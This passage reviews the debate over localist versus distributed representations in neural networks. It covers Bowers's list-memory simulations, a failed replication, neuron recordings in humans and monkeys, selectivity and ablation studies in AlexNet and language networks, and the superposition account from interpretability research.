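With a vocabulary of 30 words, the network learned many localist units in 2014 but none in the follow-up. The most likely reason is that the tasks differed. In 2014 the network had one output unit per word and could ignore order, so a hidden unit for "cot" only had to switch on the output for "cot". In the follow-up, the network had to produce the right sounds in the right order, and a unit that signals "cot" without its position is less useful for that. Both the outputs and the need for order changed between the two papers, so comparing them cannot show which change mattered. Either way, having to hold several items at once is not enough to make a network learn localist units.

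The inputs in the follow-up may have made its localist letter units easy to learn. They already had one unit per sound, so a hidden unit for *k* could pass on the signal from the input unit for *k*. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the networks trained on one word at a time had the same inputs and learned no such units.

Bowers and colleagues also tested whether networks learn localist units whenever a task is hard. The list network needed 15 million training trials with 300 words, while the network trained on the same words one at a time needed 30,000. They therefore made the one-word task harder by cutting the hidden units from 200 to 100, 50, 25 and 10. None of these four smaller networks learned a unit that scored above 0.5, even though the one with 10 hidden units needed 10 million trials.

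This control is weaker than it looks. A network with 10 or 25 hidden units has too few to give each of 30 sounds its own unit. The networks with 50 and 100 units had enough, but they needed at most 200,000 trials, so their task was far easier than recalling lists. The list-length effect in 2014 is better evidence against this explanation, because the networks with the same vocabulary all trained for the same number of trials.

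### How much of the code is localist?

Sparseness changed much less than selectivity. On average, a word activated 20% of the hidden units above 0.5 in the list network trained on 30 words, and 14% in the one trained on 300. Bowers and colleagues conclude that many units can respond to a word even when a network has localist codes. They use this to argue against Waydo and colleagues, who had taken the large number of responsive neurons as evidence against grandmother cells.

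But the same figure shows that little of the network's activity is localist. Fourteen per cent of 200 units is 28 active units. In the network they analysed most closely, 14 of the 30 sounds had a unit that scored at least 0.5. Each sound occurs in a tenth of the words, so an average word activates only 1.4 of these units. The network could depend on the other 26 or so active units, which are less selective.

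To test whether individual units were necessary for their letters, Bowers and colleagues removed the 33 units in this network with scores above 0.1 or below −0.1, one at a time. If a unit is necessary for *k*, then without it the network should fail on words with *k* and on no others. Removing any of the 29 units with positive scores had almost no effect on words without its letter, but the network failed on words with the letter only 25% of the time, on average. Removing two of the four units with negative scores had the opposite effect. Without the unit for *v*, for example, the network failed on 97% of the words that lacked *v*. Bowers and colleagues concluded that the units with negative scores tended to code for every letter but one, and that it was best not to call them localist.

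A high score did not make a unit more important. Removing one unit for *i* that scored 0.99 did no harm, while removing another that scored 0.42 made the network fail on every word with *i*. Averaging the published figures by score gives a similar result. Removing the 14 units that scored 0.5 or more caused the predicted failures 16% of the time, compared with 33% for the 15 units that scored between 0.1 and 0.5.

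Spare copies could explain why the network made no errors after losing the 0.99 unit, since the other *i* unit was still there. They do not explain why it also made no errors after losing its only *x* unit, which scored 0.86. Bowers and colleagues suggest that the network also had a distributed code for *x*. Martin goes further, arguing that partial failures look like the graceful degradation of a distributed code that includes the selective units.

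The experiment would be easier to interpret if Bowers and colleagues had also removed unselective units for comparison. They tested the damaged network on single words, but the localist units are supposed to help with lists, so a unit the network doesn't need for one word might still be essential for six.

Martin raises another problem with recording from single words in the 2014 paper, and it applies to the follow-up too. A unit that responds to *k* in a one-word list may respond to *k* only when it is in the first word, and to something else later in the list. Such a unit would resemble the position-specific codes Bowers had criticised in Botvinick and Plaut's model.

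### A failed replication

Martin, who worked with Bowers, tried to reproduce the 2014 results with newer software and could not. He trained 40 networks of the same size on the same task, five for each combination of vocabulary and list length. None had a unit that scored above 0.5, and longer lists did not produce more selective units. Yet on the hardest lists his networks got 29% correct, compared with 20% for the originals.

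He then tried long short-term memory units, a more powerful kind of recurrent unit with gates that control what it stores and discards. These networks recalled 98% of lists of seven words from the 300-word vocabulary. They had no letter-selective units, even by a much looser standard that counted any score above zero. So a network can hold seven words at once with almost no errors and have no localist units in its hidden layer's output.

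Martin also measured networks before training and found about as much selectivity as afterwards. One untrained unit scored 0.498 for a word purely because of its random starting weights. The 2014 networks started with unusually large weights, which make such chance selectivity more likely. But chance cannot explain why the original networks had no localist letter units when they held one word and 28 when they held five.

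Martin's replication was not exact, because his networks failed to learn the task with settings close to the original ones and he had to change the training method. The original finding may therefore be real but depend on details of how the networks learn. That would still be a serious limitation, because Bowers wants to explain selective neurons by a pressure that any system faces when it holds several things at once.

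Bowers and colleagues had claimed less than this in the follow-up. They wrote that they could not rule out a network that holds several familiar and new words with distributed codes. They also described models that avoid blends, for example by storing the list in temporary changes to connection weights and activating one item at a time. They offered the simulations only as a reason why the brain might have selective neurons, not as evidence that such neurons exist.

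### What neurons do when several items are in memory

If Bowers is right about that reason, neurons dedicated to particular things should stay active while a person holds several of those things in mind. Some neurons in the human medial temporal lobe do this. In 2017 Jan Kamiński, Ueli Rutishauser and colleagues recorded neurons in patients who held up to three pictures in memory. Neurons in the hippocampus and amygdala that responded most strongly to one of the pictures continued to fire at a higher rate while the patient remembered it. Neurons in the medial frontal cortex also stayed active, but their firing reflected how many pictures the patient was holding in memory, not which ones.

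These temporal lobe neurons behave much as Bowers's localist units should. But as evidence they have the same limitations as the Jennifer Aniston neuron, because the patients saw few pictures and the neurons are outside visual cortex.

Recordings from monkeys show a different solution. In 2022 Yang Xie, Liping Wang and colleagues imaged thousands of neurons in the prefrontal cortex while monkeys remembered short sequences of locations. The activity was close to a sum of separate patterns, one for each position in the sequence. The groups of neurons overlapped heavily, but the researchers could still recover each location because the patterns for each position lay along their own directions in the space of possible activity patterns.

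A example with two neurons shows how this works. Suppose one neuron's firing changes by *x* + *y* and the other's by *x* − *y*, where *x* stands for the first item and *y* for the second. Both neurons respond to both items, so neither is selective. But half the sum of the two changes is *x* and half the difference is *y*, so the blend is unambiguous.

The monkey result shows that a brain can hold several things at once without a dedicated neuron for each. It does not directly contradict Bowers, because it concerns locations on a screen rather than familiar words, faces or objects. In 2009 Botvinick and Plaut discussed his point that studies often find some neurons that code an item regardless of its order and others that code item and order together. A closer test would record from visual cortex while an animal holds one familiar individual in memory and while it holds several, and compare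 how selective the neurons are in each case.

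## 2017 to 2026: single units in deep networks and the interpretability debate

The networks in Bowers's memory simulations had a few hundred units. By 2017 computer scientists were looking inside much larger networks that recognised photographs or generated text. These deep networks have many layers of hidden units, but most learn by the same error-correcting method as PDP models. In a 2017 article, Bowers argued that deep networks counted against PDP theory, partly because many studies had found highly selective units in them.

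Some of his evidence came from recording units one at a time. Andrej Karpathy and colleagues had trained a network to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the Linux source code. One of its hidden units switched on after an opening quotation mark and stayed on until the closing one. Other evidence came from activation maximisation, in which a researcher starts with an image of random noise and alters it step by step to activate a chosen unit more strongly. If the final image resembles a recognisable object, the unit may code for that object. For one hidden unit in an image-recognition network, most of the final images looked like lighthouses.

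A lighthouse image shows what activates a unit most strongly, but not what else activates it. Bowers also noted that most of the recognisable images came from output units, which modellers assign to categories in advance. He counted a unit as localist if its strongest response was to one meaningful category. This test is much looser than the selectivity score from the 2014 simulations, so many units could pass it but fail the stricter one.

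### Random patterns and faces

Bowers's own group was already getting mixed results with the strict test. Vankov and Bowers asked whether networks learn localist units for arbitrary tasks, such as matching names to faces. Even Plaut and McClelland had expected sparser codes with less overlap for these tasks.

They first paired random input patterns with random outputs. They varied the number of patterns, the share of active inputs and the size of the hidden layer, and trained ten networks in each of 36 conditions. No unit scored above 0.3, and the group's usual cut-off was 0.5. Giving ten related patterns the same output made no difference.

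Vankov and Bowers trained networks with 500 hidden units on 400 photographs of 40 people. When every photograph had its own output, no localist units appeared. When all ten photographs of a person shared an output, the networks learned an average of six units that each picked out one person. Task difficulty cannot explain why these units appeared, since the networks needed almost six times as much training to learn a separate output for each photograph. Vankov and Bowers said they had no good idea why the results differed.

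Localist units may emerge partly because the members of a category share a feature. In *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018) trained small networks to sort artificial patterns into ten classes. Every pattern in a class had the same block of active inputs, and the rest of the pattern was random. Usually up to 10% of the hidden units were localist, though the researchers counted any unit that scored above 0.05 as localist. When they randomly switched off about 40% of the shared block, the localist units disappeared.

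The same experiments suggested that losing units can favour localist codes, reversing an old argument for distributed ones. Gale and colleagues used dropout, a training method that disables a random share of units at each step. The average number of localist units rose from 18 without dropout to 74 when they disabled 90% of the units. They reasoned that a distributed code always loses some information when a fifth of the units are lost, whereas a single localist unit has a four in five chance of surviving. The average loss is the same in both cases, so a localist code gains only if it has spare copies. The networks seemed to have them, since 74 localist units is far more than ten classes need.

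These networks learned very few localist hidden units when each class had its own output unit. The 2014 networks also had one output unit per word, yet learned many localist word units. It is hard to find one rule that covers both results.

### A butterfly detector that misses butterflies

The group then tested the kind of network that the lighthouse example came from. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) studied AlexNet, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories and whose success in 2012 helped start the current era of deep learning. They recorded from about 5,200 units in its last three hidden layers while it processed the 721,536 photographs it classified correctly, and found that none of the units was localist by the 2014 standard.

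Other researchers had reported many selective units in such networks because they used more generous measures. One of these, precision, takes the 60 images that activate a unit most and asks what share belongs to a single category. Another compares a unit's average activation for a category, *μ*<sub>A</sub>, with its average for everything else, *μ*<sub>not A</sub>:

*class selectivity = (μ<sub>A</sub> − μ<sub>not A</sub>) / (μ<sub>A</sub> + μ<sub>not A</sub>)*

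On this second measure, 1,487 of the 2,239 units tested in one layer scored above 0.9. But a unit that is inactive for nearly all inputs can score close to 1 even if it responds to only a few members of its category.

Of the 60 images that activated one unit most strongly, 59 showed Monarch butterflies, which made the unit look like a Monarch detector. But those 59 were only 5% of the 1,241 Monarch photographs that the network classified correctly, and another 72 did not activate the unit at all. Gale and colleagues also found that nearly all the images above the threshold that best separated Monarchs from other images showed something else.

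This last result makes the unit look worse than it is, because Monarchs are so rare among the photographs. Suppose a threshold passes 90% of the Monarchs and only 8% of the other images, which would match the unit's overall score. About 1,100 Monarchs and 58,000 other images would pass. Although 98% of these would not be Monarchs, an image that passed would still be about eleven times as likely to be a Monarch as one picked at random. A better reason to deny that AlexNet has butterfly detectors is that, at a threshold high enough to exclude all other categories, even the best unit in the sample detected only 8% of its own category, whereas a localist unit would detect all of it.

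Gale and colleagues also tested activation maximisation by asking more than 300 volunteers whether sets of generated images had an object in common. Fewer than 5% of the hidden units, compared with 59% of the output units, had images in which at least 80% of the volunteers who saw them reported a common object. Everyone saw dogs in the images for one hidden unit, and the photograph that activated it most was of a retriever, but the unit's average activation was highest for computer monitors. Generated images that look like lighthouses are therefore weak evidence that a unit responds selectively to lighthouses.

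The group had now rejected some of the evidence that Bowers used in 2017. Gale and colleagues still thought the result fitted his theory, because AlexNet identifies one image at a time and so never has to hold several things at once. They acknowledged that the memory networks were also much smaller, which might explain the difference. They also noted reports of very selective units in image-generating networks, where the superposition catastrophe is not an issue. A year later, Martin described failing to reproduce the 2014 results. That failure removed much of the reason for preferring Bowers's explanation.

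### Does removing a selective unit matter?

Martin also found that selectivity rises when members of a category resemble one another and differ from other categories. In one experiment he added four bright pixels to images of handwritten digits, in a different place for each digit. Networks trained on these images learned faster and had more selective units. In another, he shuffled the images of some digits together so that their labels became arbitrary, and selectivity for those digits fell. If arbitrary tasks favour dedicated units, one would expect it to rise. The fall does fit the results with faces and with shared blocks of inputs.

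A network can also classify a category correctly without units selective for it. In one of Martin's simulations, the network correctly classified every member of one class, although no unit responded more selectively to that class than to the others.

He then removed units one at a time from an image classifier with 704 units. If selectivity reveals what a unit is for, removing the unit should do the most harm to the category it is most selective for. That happened for only 17% to 31% of the units, depending on how Martin measured selectivity and harm. He counted a unit as specialised if removing it caused a sizeable drop in accuracy on one category and most of the resulting errors were in that category. The 36 units that qualified, about 5%, were less selective than the average unit. This was a single small network, and other researchers have found a closer match between selectivity and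 the effect of removal in larger ones, but the result shows that a unit can be selective for one category and matter more for another.

Martin reviews studies of language networks that offer evidence for both single-unit and distributed coding. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character in product reviews. A single unit out of 4,096 was enough to tell whether a film review was positive or negative 92% of the time, and setting that unit high or low made the network write positive or negative reviews. In 2019 Jonathan Donnelly and Adam Roegiest found that they could predict sentiment almost as well without that unit. Accuracy barely fell even after they removed the 4,000 most predictive units, so the network also had a distributed code for sentiment.

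Yair Lakretz and colleagues found units that the network did need. In a sentence such as "The boy near the cars greets the girl", a network has to store the fact that "boy" is singular until it reaches the verb. One unit did this for singular subjects and another for plural ones. Removing them harmed performance when a distracting noun came between subject and verb, but not when the verb came straight after the subject. This result is closer to what Bowers's theory predicts, because the units matter when the network has to hold information while it processes other words. But they code for grammatical number, which is much more general than a familiar word or face.

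### Superposition as a way of storing features

Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how neural networks work from their internal activity, faced a similar problem because many units respond to several unrelated things. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), most of them at the AI company Anthropic, reported that units with one clear meaning seemed rare in large language models. They explained this by proposing that networks store more features than they have dimensions, which they called superposition. A feature is a property of the input, such as the presence of a curve or a famous person's name. Superposition in this sense is a way of packing features into a network, whereas von der Malsburg described a loss of information.

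In this account, each feature is a direction in the space of possible activity patterns. For a layer with two units, that space is two-dimensional, and a direction can run along one unit's axis or involve both units. If a feature lies along a unit's axis and no other feature overlaps with it, the unit is localist for that feature. Otherwise, a researcher can't tell from any single unit whether the feature is present, and has to find the feature's direction.

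Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to compress a list of features, *x*, and then recover it:

*h = Wx*

*x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)*

Here *h* is the compressed pattern, and each column of *W* is the direction for one feature. To recover a feature, the network computes how far *h* extends along that feature's direction and adds an adjustment, *b*. ReLU then sets any negative result to zero.

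With five dimensions for 20 features, the network stored only the five most important features when all 20 were always active, each in its own dimension. When features were rarely active, it stored more than five, in overlapping directions.

This partly supports Bowers's intuition, since activating many things at once did push the network towards separate codes. But items can have separate directions without having separate units, as in the example where two neurons each responded to both items.

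### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store five equally important features in two dimensions, with each feature active 5% of the time. The features' directions formed a regular pentagon, with neighboring directions 72 degrees apart. The table gives the network's readout for each feature before the adjustment and ReLU, taking each direction to have length 1.

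| Feature's direction | Only 72° active | 0° and 72° active | 0° and 144° active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.31 | 1.31 | 0.19 |
| 72° | 1.00 | 1.31 | 0.62 |
| 144° | 0.31 | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| 216° | −0.81 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| 288° | −0.81 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

When only one feature is active, ReLU removes the negative readings and subtracting 0.31 removes the two false positives, leaving the correct feature. Two neighbouring features also stand out clearly when both are active. But if the features at 0° and 144° are both active, each reads only 0.19, while the inactive feature between them reads 0.62. Subtracting 0.31 then removes both active features and leaves the inactive one.

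This is a superposition catastrophe in von der Malsburg's sense. The two directions add up to a pattern that points to 72° and has length 0.62. Features in these networks can take any strength from 0 to 1, so the same pattern also arises when the feature at 72° is active alone at strength 0.62. It is impossible to tell from the pattern alone which of these happened.

The network can tolerate this because it is rare. If each feature is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, then 90% of the inputs that contain any feature contain exactly one. A short-term memory for lists can't rely on this rarity, because it always has to hold several items.

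More dimensions solve this problem, as long as only a small share of the possible items is active. Suppose a network has 1,000 units and gives each of 30,000 words a random direction of length 1. When seven words are active, the reading for each is about 1, while the reading for an absent word is typically within about 0.08 of zero. A threshold of 0.5 would almost never misclassify a word, although every unit takes part in the pattern for every word. With 500 words active, the typical error would be about 0.7 and the readings would be useless. People hold only a few words in mind at once, so overlapping codes can work for short-term memory. A large enough network therefore does not have to learn localist units in order to hold several words at once.

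### Composition and ambiguous lists

PDP modellers want a distributed code to give similar things similar patterns, which random directions don't do. Chris Olah of Anthropic, drawing on a 1989 paper by Simon Thorpe, later separated two ideas that people call distributed representation. In composition, a network represents a thing by combining features that other things also have, such as a colour and a shape. This lets it apply what it has learned about red squares and green circles to a red circle. In superposition, a network saves space by storing more features than it has dimensions.

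Composition alone can cause a superposition catastrophe. Martin describes Frank Rosenblatt's 1961 example of a network with one unit each for *triangle*, *square*, *top* and *bottom*. A triangle above a square turns on all four units, and so does a square above a triangle. With four units for four features, nothing is in superposition in the interpretability sense, and each unit responds to exactly one feature. The blend is still ambiguous because it doesn't show which shape is on top.

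The letter units that Bowers's group found in 2014 have the same weakness. A list of "bat" and "cop" contains the same letters in the same places as a list of "bap" and "cot", so units that detect single letters cannot distinguish the two lists. The network also needs to represent which letters belong together. Either a localist unit for each word or a different direction for each word, spread over many units, would do this. Martin's long short-term memory networks, which recalled nearly all their lists without localist units in their output, must have distinguished the words in some other way.
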